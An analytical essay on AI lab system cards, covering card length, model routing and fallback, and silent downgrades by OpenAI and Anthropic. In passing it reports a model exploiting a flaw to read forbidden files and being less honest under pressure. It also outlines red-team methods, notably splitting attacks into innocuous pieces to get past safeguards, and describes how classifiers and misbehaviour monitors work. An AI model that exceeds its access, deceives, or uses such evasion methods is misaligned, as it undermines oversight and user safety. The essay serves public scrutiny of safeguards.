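At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for easy non-fiction, the card would take about five and a half hours to read. Few people can read a discussion of virus shells or grader awareness that fast. At 120 words a minute, which allows for rereading and checking the tables, it would take about 11 hours. Neither estimate includes time spent on the charts, which the text copy omits.

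At 500 words a page, a common rule of thumb for single-spaced text, 319 pages would hold about 160,000 words, twice the estimate from the character count. The actual density is about 250 words a page because charts, tables and white space take up so much of the document. If the September card has the same density, it contains about 53,000 words and would take 4 to 7.5 hours to read.

One system card is manageable for someone who reads them professionally. But from June to November 2026, Anthropic published at least five (for Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), plus the August risk report. Hardly anyone outside the field will read them all, so most people depend on the executive summaries or on someone else's review.

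### Does a longer card mean a more open lab?

In July 2026, the AI researchers David Rein and Andy Jones discussed the length of system cards. Rein praised long reports, and Jones described how much length varied between labs. Together, their remarks suggest a ranking with Anthropic at the top and Google near the bottom.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison gives this ranking some support. Anthropic had the longest card and the most pages on dangerous capabilities, 36 compared with 16 for OpenAI, eight for Google and one for Meta. Reporting more tests takes more pages and gives outsiders more to check.

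But in the middle of the ranking, length is a poor guide to what a document discloses. DeepSeek's report on R1 was five pages longer than Google's card but had nothing on safety evaluations. OpenAI's card was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's but had five pages on tests by outsiders, compared with Anthropic's two. The institute rated Google's three pages on cyberattacks as highly detailed and OpenAI's eight as moderately detailed. Google had also released its test suite for others to use, which is more useful to a researcher than five more pages of description.

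Readers can also miss important information in a long card, even when nobody intends to hide it. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these documents, wrote of the Fable 5 card that at 319 pages "you have to say ‘okay sure’ and skip over various things". Readers with less experience of system cards presumably skip more.

The usual reply is that specialists find the important passages and tell everyone else, and this worked for Fable 5. Within an hour of the card's appearance on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a reader had quoted the paragraph about the hidden safeguard. Mowshowitz began the review with the problem with the classifiers.

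This is only one case, though, and an easy one, because the paragraph concerned work on AI models, which many of the forum's readers do or follow closely. A weakness that affects teenagers or hospital staff may not get as much attention on the first afternoon.

Reviewers also look mainly for changes. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.1 card focuses on "areas of change" because the cards are now so frequent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the same approach and dismisses the training section in one sentence, as having no meaningful differences from earlier versions. This is sensible for the fifth card in five months, but reviewers can easily miss an omission that was there from the start.

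A careful reader also can't find information that a lab left out. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have crossed it. A sentence from Anthropic stating the cutoff might answer that question, but more pages of results wouldn't.

Length is therefore a weak sign of openness. We learn something from the difference between a lab that publishes 300 pages and one that publishes nothing, but very little from the difference between 26 pages and 77. It would be fairer to ask the same questions about every lab, such as whether it gives numerical results, compares them with human performance and lets outsiders repeat the test, and to include companion documents as well as the card.

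For readers with ten minutes, the summary matters more than the card's total length. Fable 5's card has a two-page summary. Judged by its summary, the September card is more open, though it is a third shorter overall. The summary runs to just over three pages, and in it Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent models and that, during an outside test, it exploited a flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

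### Why a card can get shorter

A lab doesn't have to repeat an argument it has already published. When Anthropic judged whether Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could automate AI research, it inferred that both fell short of the threshold because a more capable model already had. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had to make a new assessment.

Later cards refer back in the same way. In July, Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low alignment risk. It also reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September, Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5.5 on the August risk report. A reader who follows the reference loses no information if the earlier analysis fits the new model.

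The September card for Fable 5.1 is 105 pages shorter than the Fable 5 card, and reuse explains only part of the drop. The alignment part accounts for 70 of those pages. Referring to the August report saves the most space in the section that updates the overall alignment risk assessment, but that section is in a different part and shrank only from about five pages to three.

Most of the 70 pages cut between June and September had reported tests. In June, Anthropic spent 29 pages on targeted evaluations of behaviour, including honesty, diligence and adherence to the principles it trains the model to follow. The closest equivalent in September is five pages on honesty. Analysis of the model's internal workings fell from 20 pages to four, and a 14-page section on whether the model knows it is being tested no longer has its own heading. The main automated audit shrank by only about three pages.

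Some of this material moved to other sections. For instance, the September card's review of the model's training data includes three pages on how often the model mentions being graded. Anthropic may also have run some of the missing tests without reporting them, or dropped them because it thought it had learned little from them.

Readers can't assume that the missing results would have matched the June ones. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit as a whole but worse on honesty under pressure, so even closely related models can differ, with one better on some measures and worse on others. A risk argument written for an earlier model can cover a new one if its assumptions still hold, but a test result describes only the model tested.

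## What the cards say about routing and fallback

A customer who wants to know which model will answer a request needs six facts: what triggers a switch, which model takes over, whether the user is told, how often switches happen, whether developers can change the setup, and which configuration the lab tested. The table gives these facts for four cards, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. "Not stated" means the card's passages on switching and safeguards don't address the point. The table doesn't cover cards from Google, Meta or xAI.

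| Question | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a switch? | Type of conversation, complexity, need for tools, stated intent; a usage limit | Classifiers for cyber, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development | Classifiers for high-risk areas such as cyber and biology | No switch described; classifiers and monitors trigger blocks and pauses |
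| Which model takes over? | The fast model, the reasoning model, or a mini version of either | The latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) | Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, for cyber | None named |
| Does the user get a notice? | Not stated | Yes in the apps; elsewhere a signal to the software | Not stated in the cyber part | For some pauses, in some products |
| How often does it happen? | Not stated | 20.9% of trials on one coding benchmark | For cyber, less often than Fable 5 at launch but more often than Opus 5 | Not stated |
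| Can a developer change it? | Yes, by choosing a model directly | Yes in the main programming interface, but not everywhere | By applying for Mythos 5.1 | By applying for trusted access |
| What did the lab test? | Each model separately | Mythos 5 or Fable 5, depending on the test | Cyber ability without safeguards; the filters on Fable 5.1 | The model alone for many tests; the model with safeguards in searches for jailbreaks |

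Of the four cards, only the Fable 5 card explains what happens in each kind of product. The GPT-5 card names the models and the signals the router uses, but doesn't describe what the user sees on screen. Questions about routing and fallback don't fit GPT-6 Astra well, because its safeguards stop or change an answer instead of passing the request to another model.

The answers about how often fallback happens are the weakest. The figure for Fable 5 comes from Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. According to a vendor's blog citing the card (Digital Applied, 2026), about a fifth of the trials hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. This is a poor guide to how often fallback happens when someone is planning a holiday or editing a letter.

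### GPT-5's router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions the router in its opening paragraph. Users can influence which model the router chooses, for example by writing "think hard about this" in a prompt, which it treats as a sign that they want the reasoning model.

OpenAI also discloses signals it uses to train the router, including when users manually switch models, how often they prefer particular answers, and measured correctness. The first two reflect what users prefer, which isn't always the most accurate answer. Because OpenAI trains the router continuously, the same question may go to the fast model one month and the reasoning model the next, so users can't tell from the card which model will answer.

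Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model handles the remaining questions. The paragraph doesn't give the limits or mention a message telling users about the switch. Developers have more control because the API gives them direct access to the reasoning model and two smaller versions of it.

Accuracy depends heavily on which model answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5's models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The reasoning model answered 55% correctly, the fast model 46% and the mini reasoning model 22%. The mini model gave fewer wrong answers than the full reasoning model (26% against 40%) because it declined to answer more often. A user switched to the mini model after running out of allowance may therefore notice that it declines more questions before noticing any errors.

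The models also differed in safety. On jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output in 99.5% of cases and the fast model in 93.4%, so the fast model produced unsafe output about 13 times as often.

Testing the models separately was the right way to find such gaps. But the system card doesn't give the share of messages the router sends to each model, which a reader would also need to work out what a typical ChatGPT user receives. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, which runs the reasoning model with more computation. It treated the reasoning model's results as strong proxies instead.

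When GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, automatic switching replaced the menu that paying ChatGPT users had used to pick a model. Many soon complained that the new system was worse, and many missed GPT-4o, the model they had been using. On August 8, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the switching had broken down for part of launch day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and added a menu for choosing between the fast and reasoning modes.

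On launch day, the card described the router's design but didn't help readers tell a broken router from a weak model. Labeling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it would have helped.

OpenAI presented the router as temporary. It planned to combine GPT-5's abilities in a single model "in the near future". This would remove the need to route queries by difficulty, but OpenAI would still need a cheaper model for users who reached their usage limits.

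### Fable 5's fallback, product by product

Anthropic describes Fable 5's switching in section 1.5 of the June card, starting with the four kinds of classifier that can cause it. The classifier for frontier AI development covers work such as building software to prepare a large model's training data, running training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says this classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research. It says the classifier is there because Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards.

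Fable 5 also has an older set of classifiers, which Anthropic uses on all its recent frontier models, that block harmful chemical and biological requests outright. A biology question can therefore be answered by Fable 5, answered by Opus 4.8, or blocked. Because Opus 4.8 has these classifiers too, a question that falls back to it may still be blocked.

Products differ in how they handle a request that triggers one of the new classifiers. Anthropic's website and its desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model handled it.

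In the Messages API, the main interface other companies' software uses to reach Claude, the default block comes with a reason and a category that a program can read. A developer can write code that sends the blocked request to another model, or have Anthropic's servers do this automatically. With the automatic option, the response records the fallback.

In a third group, which Anthropic calls "some Claude interfaces", fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off. The software emits a "session event" each time. Anthropic does not name these interfaces in the passage or say whether the event appears on screen.

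This is a much better account than GPT-5's, but outside Anthropic's own apps the notice goes to the developer's software. Suppose a company builds a study aid for nursing students on Fable 5 and turns on automatic fallback. When a student's question about a toxin goes to Opus 4.8, the company's program is notified, but the student learns of it only if the company displays the notice. Anthropic could require companies to pass the notice on, though it could reasonably reply that it doesn't control what they display.

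The passage describes what happens to a flagged request but not whether the next request in the same session returns to Fable 5. This hardly matters for a single question, but a coding agent may make hundreds of requests for one task, and its owner would want to know whether one flagged request means that a weaker model handles the rest.

Anthropic rewrote all of this text on June 11, after dropping its hidden safeguard. The original safeguard still appears in the current version's changelog and model welfare section. Anyone citing the card as evidence of what Anthropic told its users should therefore say which version they mean.

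### Later Claude models

The June card names the most recent Opus model as the fallback. Opus 5 came out on July 24, so by that rule it should have replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In September, however, Anthropic said that flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.1 would go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces.

The section on cyber safeguards gives no reason, but the test results suggest one. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the 8.8% that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has cyber safeguards, but they trigger less readily than Fable's. Sending the most suspicious requests to Opus 5 would have weakened the protection. If this was the reason, it was a good one, and stating it would have kept customers from assuming that "latest" still applied.

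The September card gives more detail on how a request gets flagged. A probe uses the model's internal activity to pick out traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the outcome depends on both results. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges, and later added attacks that its own automated testers devised.

Anthropic also changed which work it permits. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the files computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so the rule should favour defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that it will also block some people who have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

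Because of this change, a user who asks for a vulnerability search in source code may now get Fable 5.1 itself, but the card reports no cyber ability scores for that model. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and left the scores out. That judgment follows for the tasks it tested, but may not hold for searches that Fable 5.1 handles itself.

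In the September card, Anthropic often writes that its classifiers "block" a request, even when the request falls back to Opus 4.8. This could mislead a careful reader, since someone who reads only about blocking would expect no answer.

The name "Fable 5.1" also changes meaning. In the introduction, it means the public model with its safeguards. In the part on harmful requests, Anthropic ran every test without the additional safeguards it applies in production. "Fable 5.1" there means the model with the chat site's system prompt, and "Mythos 5.1" means the same model without a system prompt. Anthropic explains this at the start of that part, but a customer who looks up a single score could easily assume the safeguards were on.

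According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November release is again one model in two forms. When reviewing the pair, Mowshowitz writes about "Mythos" by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. This makes sense for a reviewer interested in what the model can do, but most readers of the review can only use Fable.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 series

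In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The long and specific safeguards section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several ways Astra's own answer can stop or change, but it names no substitute model.

A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules determines whether to block the response. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the text stops appearing on the user's screen during a separate check, after which the answer either resumes or ends.

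A different system looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user, such as deleting files without being asked. It can pause or end a conversation. In some products, users can read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to continue, but conversations that the system stops in the API can't resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. OpenAI can't always give a detailed explanation because it promises some customers that it will not retain their data.

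OpenAI discloses gaps in this system. One of its older APIs doesn't have the monitoring. In another, some requests carry no information linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

OpenAI's account-level safeguard is the closest to a hidden switch between models. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter limit on what it will help with. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the cyber requests with both offensive and defensive uses that it would normally accept. OpenAI also trained a stricter limit for biology. Because the same model answers under the same name, users couldn't tell from a model label which limit applied.

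OpenAI discloses this practice in the card, but doesn't say in those passages whether the account holder learns of the change. According to the section on enforcement, OpenAI may prompt a user to apply for a trusted access programme, which would be a strong hint. Even without notice, a user can see an outright refusal, but a vaguer answer is harder to spot. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give general but safe answers to some questions that older models would have refused.

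Two people using GPT-6 Astra may get very different results, depending on their account status. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (one that shows a vulnerability is real) with standard access, and 92% with the access given to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The rest of the series is harder to follow because OpenAI spreads the information over several documents. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, appear in an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on September 22. The appendix refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the two models' safeguards. GPT-6.1 Terra has its own document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26.

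OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. OpenAI found that both resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this with approval in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also strengthened its protection against distillation, which is one of the triggers for fallback in Fable 5.

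### What labs put in product documentation

OpenAI's website for developers has much of the information they need when a program stops working. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. For customers whose data it doesn't retain, OpenAI also acts on individual requests. The error can arrive in the middle of an answer.

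If a company doesn't attach a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may respond to one user's suspicious behaviour by cutting off the whole organisation, including users who did nothing suspicious. With identifiers, it can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person. The Astra card says that identifiers help OpenAI aim its enforcement at the right person, but a company that reads only the card might not realise that without them it could lose access entirely.

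Developers often refer to a particular model in their programs by a general name, called an alias. On the same page, OpenAI warns that the model behind an alias for cyber work can change and depends on the access it has approved. Two companies could therefore send the same request to the same alias and reach different models. This is reasonable for a programme with several levels of access, but it makes test results harder to reproduce.

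OpenAI adds that the safeguards in Codex, its coding agent, differ from those in the API, and links to a separate page about them. The difference matters because Codex is where OpenAI has rerouted users' requests to another model.

Anthropic's Fable 5 card covers what a developer receives after a block and how to set up fallback. For the full list of permitted and restricted cyber work, the September card refers readers to a blog post on Anthropic's safeguards and jailbreak framework. Anthropic also has a help page about its cyber classifiers.

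A gap in a card is therefore weak evidence of secrecy, since the missing fact may be in the documentation. But the cards are a better record of changes. Anthropic's June card and OpenAI's Astra card both have dated changelogs, while OpenAI's page for developers has no date, so readers can see what the company tells customers now but not what it told them in September. Ideally, a lab would explain the practical details in its documentation and summarise them in the card, where later changes are recorded.

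### Does telling users help attackers?

OpenAI's tests of Astra give some support to Anthropic's argument that people can probe a visible safeguard. OpenAI told outside specialists which stage of its safeguards had made each blocking decision, and it reports that this helped them probe for weak points far more systematically than they could have as ordinary users. For similar reasons, OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards and shared its detailed biological scenarios with a few trusted outsiders.

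A notice saying "Opus 4.8 answered this question" reveals much less than a diagram of the defences. An attacker would learn from it that the request crossed a boundary, but not which classifier fired or how close the request came to passing. Attackers who send hundreds of variations can often detect the switch anyway from the quality of the answers. Ordinary users ask once and have nothing to compare, so withholding the notice harms them more than it hinders attackers.

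Anthropic's own tests also suggest that good classifiers can remain effective when attackers get some feedback. In one test, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to Fable 5.1. It learned when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours testing the same safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

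It came closest by splitting attacks into harmless-looking pieces. In four sessions, the testers got a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the dangerous parts. This method depends on knowing which requests the policy allows, and a notice about fallback adds little to that knowledge. Neither exercise compared attackers who received feedback with attackers who received none, so nobody has measured how much a notice reduces security.

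Distillation is a better reason not to tell users about a fallback. Someone who collects thousands of Fable 5 answers to train a rival model would want to discard those that came from Opus 4.8, and a label makes that easy. Anthropic still includes distillation among the triggers for visible fallback. Either it thinks labels help distillers only a little, or it has decided that honesty with other users matters more.

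The main argument for telling users when a classifier is triggered is that classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and expects to block some harmless work. OpenAI warns that its systems may flag legitimate security research. Both companies offer vetted users a way around the restrictions, and OpenAI accepts appeals. These options don't help a researcher who doesn't know that a classifier was triggered and concludes that the model is bad at virology.

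When a system routes questions for speed, there is almost no security reason to hide which model answered. An attacker might try to steer a question towards GPT-5's fast model, which is easier to jailbreak, but OpenAI had already published the signals the router uses and both models' jailbreak scores. Naming the model beside each answer would have revealed little more.

Anthropic's restriction on AI development work also deserves particular suspicion when the company applies it without telling users. Anthropic gives a safety reason for the restriction, but it also hinders competitors, and Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Customers have good reason to insist on being told when a lab gains commercially from giving them a weaker answer.

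The best compromise is to tell every user that a switch happened and which model answered, to give developers the broad reason, and to keep the classifiers' thresholds private. Account-wide restrictions like Astra's need a separate notice because the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's current rules for Fable 5 come close to this in its own apps, but not in other companies' products, where the user may never see the notice.

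## Three cases of switching or weakening without notice

Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI twice began passing users' messages to another model without reliably telling them, and Anthropic released a model that gave some people deliberately weakened answers. In each case, the company had already published something about the practice, but not always enough for users to recognise what was happening.

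### ChatGPT's safety router (September 2025)

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gives signs of "acute distress" as an example of what would trigger the switch. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The post doesn't mention notifying users.

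Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o complained that some replies didn't sound like it. On September 27, an X user published technical data from ChatGPT indicating that a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" was answering some messages. OpenAI had not documented a model of that name.

The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges between a user and the chatbot. The user had chosen GPT-5's automatic mode, so the switching wasn't limited to GPT-4o. GPT-5 answered the request "Distil that last reply for me". The safety model answered when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using a name they had given the chatbot.

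Lex concluded that affection and questions about the chatbot's persona could trigger the router, as well as distress. The data record which model answered, so they are good evidence that a switch took place but weaker evidence of its cause. The two requests that Lex calls an A/B test both came from an existing set of conversations, and earlier messages may also have influenced the router. Lex's further claim that OpenAI was policing emotional attachment to the chatbot is a guess about motive.

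Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety router that might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router assessed each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

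Lex regards this as a contradiction of the September 2 post, which is slightly overstated because OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. Still, someone who read the post would have expected the router to activate during a crisis, but not in response to a compliment. The Decoder, a technology news site, also noted that Turley's description was broader than the original, and reported that users had found signs of a second substitute model, apparently for requests that might involve something illegal.

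Answering "when asked" is poor notice because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. When OpenAI brought back manual model selection in August, The Decoder reported that hovering over ChatGPT's "Regenerate" button showed which model had written an answer. But few people would think to look there when the menu already shows GPT-4o.

Paying subscribers were particularly angry. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the router off, and that one called the model menu "basically UI theater". In another complaint, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user reported that a question about politics in an imaginary company had triggered the switch.

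ChatGPT did at some point display a notice. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes a message under some answers saying that GPT-5 had responded, although the menu still showed GPT-4o. Naming the model was clearly better than giving no notice, but the message gave no reason for the switch, and the user was unsure whether OpenAI had substituted the model or merely mislabelled the answer.

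On October 3, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did, so it would receive sensitive messages from people using automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI still promised to name the active model "when asked".

OpenAI then published the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on October 27. OpenAI's summary of the addendum describes a comparison between the August and October versions of the default model and doesn't mention routing. OpenAI also added useful tests of how a model answers when conversations involve mental health or emotional reliance on the chatbot, but these don't address the September complaints about which model was answering.

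OpenAI did mention the router the same day, in one clause of its blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company says there that it has rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The post also contains the best evidence for doing so. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in conversations that suggested emotional reliance.

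These results support the router as it worked after October 3, but they don't show whether people got better answers in September, because the comparison doesn't include the safety model that users had found in their data.

The post also helps explain why harmless messages triggered the router. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It will flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so more than 95% of its alarms will be false. OpenAI says in a footnote about measuring such conversations that it has to tolerate some false positives.

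A false alarm does little harm compared with missing a suicidal message, so a sensitive router is defensible. But if most of the people it affects are not in danger, OpenAI can't justify not telling them about the switch by saying they are too fragile to know. The dispute over GPT-4o itself ended on February 13, 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

### GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026)

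GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards. The release drew an allegation that OpenAI had broken California law.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, discloses that the safeguards include "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". The card mentions this twice in almost the same words, each time in the middle of a list. It doesn't name the other model or mention notifying the user.

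The card is more informative about mistakes. As with GPT-6 Astra, a second model reviewed whatever a fast classifier had flagged. In a test of this second model, only 37.1% of the user prompts it flagged, and 24.1% of the coding model's responses it flagged, belonged in the restricted categories. OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases and successful jailbreaks, so these figures don't give the error rate for ordinary work. OpenAI said in the card that it would accept some false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous requests.

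OpenAI put the missing details on a page for developers. *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the fallback and says the company expects the switching to affect "a very small portion of traffic". At that point, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message when a switch happened. OpenAI promised the same message in its other Codex products "in the next few days".

OpenAI had therefore turned on the switching before most users could see it. Since late 2025, Codex had already automatically offered to move users to a smaller model when they reached 90% of a usage limit. A security fallback can't always wait for the user's permission, but OpenAI could have shown a similar message from the first day.

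On the afternoon of February 12, a Codex subscriber noticed that the program had become much slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, the subscriber describes turning on detailed logs and finding GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had responded. The switching happened again later, even after the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

The log entry makes this report much stronger evidence than a complaint about speed, but it doesn't show why the switch happened. The subscriber suggested the cyber safeguard only as a possible explanation.

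Others complained that OpenAI was flagging people who weren't doing security work. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of locking customers out with "false triggers". The thread also reproduces OpenAI's plan to add notices to all its Codex products, with a link to the identity check.

A bug may have caused some of these mistakes. A commenter replying to usefulposter on Hacker News wrote that one had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, but did not say how many people it had affected. OpenAI acknowledges on its page that its systems may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and asks users to report such cases.

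Many of the early checks applied to whole accounts, so a false alarm could affect more than the request that caused it. A developer might trigger the monitor with one question about passwords and then get GPT-5.2 for unrelated work. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would limit the damage.

In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios and GPT-5.2, the substitute, completed 47%. But in three categories of cyber challenge run by Irregular, an outside security company, GPT-5.2 did as well as GPT-5.3-Codex or better. Irregular ran the two models with different software, however. The switch may therefore have reduced the danger less than OpenAI's figures suggest. Programmers paying for the newer model still had reason to want to know about the switch.

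A careful reader of the card could have predicted that OpenAI would switch some requests, but could not have recognised a switch when it happened. OpenAI's developer page named the fallback model, but users had no reason to look there unless they already suspected a security check. The notices OpenAI had promised would have solved most of the problem, and it should have waited the few extra days for them.

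### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard (June 2026)

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of restriction. The launch post said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". This passage doesn't list frontier AI model development among the subjects. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert quotes it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

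Anthropic described that restriction in section 1.5 of the system card. For requests about building frontier models, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the instructions it received or the way it processed them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

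Some press reports confused the two kinds of restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic didn't disclose this in its documentation. Both statements are wrong. Fallback for cybersecurity and biology came with a notice from launch. The hidden safeguard didn't reroute anything, and Anthropic had described it in the system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguishes the two correctly.

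The 0.03% estimate is also easy to misread because it is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask how to train a frontier model. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. If they sent a larger share of all requests, that percentage would be lower. Anthropic didn't publish the data needed to calculate the actual percentage, or say how many of the affected requests it expected to be false alarms.

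### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic restricted this work to avoid speeding up less careful developers, especially those willing to break its terms, though it said it was unsure how severe the risk was. It hid the safeguard to release the model sooner and flag fewer harmless requests.

Lambert found the visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted them as consistent. Lambert objected to the hidden restriction because it made the model untrustworthy for Lambert's work, which is building models. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it had for the other subjects. Lambert also suspected the company was mainly protecting its competitive position.

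Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it would strengthen the claim that labs use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Goldman reported that some AI safety experts who normally side with Anthropic joined the criticism.

Two other critics objected to limits on who could use the model rather than to whether users were told. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hinder medical research that involves AI.

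A visible notice addresses Lambert's main objection but not Howard's, because a rival that Anthropic openly refuses to help is still at a disadvantage. The notice partly addresses Neyshabur's objection, because a cancer researcher who sees it knows that the classifier has flagged the wrong person and can report the mistake. Under the hidden safeguard, Anthropic could say that it was targeting only a narrow kind of work, and nobody outside the company could check.

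The accounts by Lambert, Willison and Goldman include no example of an answer that the safeguard had weakened. People were reacting to the policy in the card, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the paragraph. Engadget's statement that researchers "noted something odd" in the model's behaviour is therefore misleading about how the story began. Willison believes that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind.

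### The apology and the revised card

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised in statements to Fortune and WIRED and promised to make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

The drawback of the visible version is that some people with harmless requests that the hidden safeguard would not have affected may now get an answer from an older model. But they will know about it, and can rephrase the question or take it elsewhere. The original estimate of 0.03% doesn't apply to the new safeguard, and the revised section of the card gives no replacement.

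When Anthropic rewrote section 1.5 of the card on June 11, it also deleted a footnote about how the hidden safeguard affected the model's alignment. Anthropic considered the footnote no longer relevant.

The changelog shows that something changed, but a new reader would struggle to understand the controversy from it. Neither the changelog nor the surviving passage on the first safeguard includes the fact that users received no notice. Section 1.5 also no longer includes the estimate of affected traffic. Anyone who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or rely on people who quoted it, such as Lambert and Willison. Anthropic could have kept the old text in an appendix.

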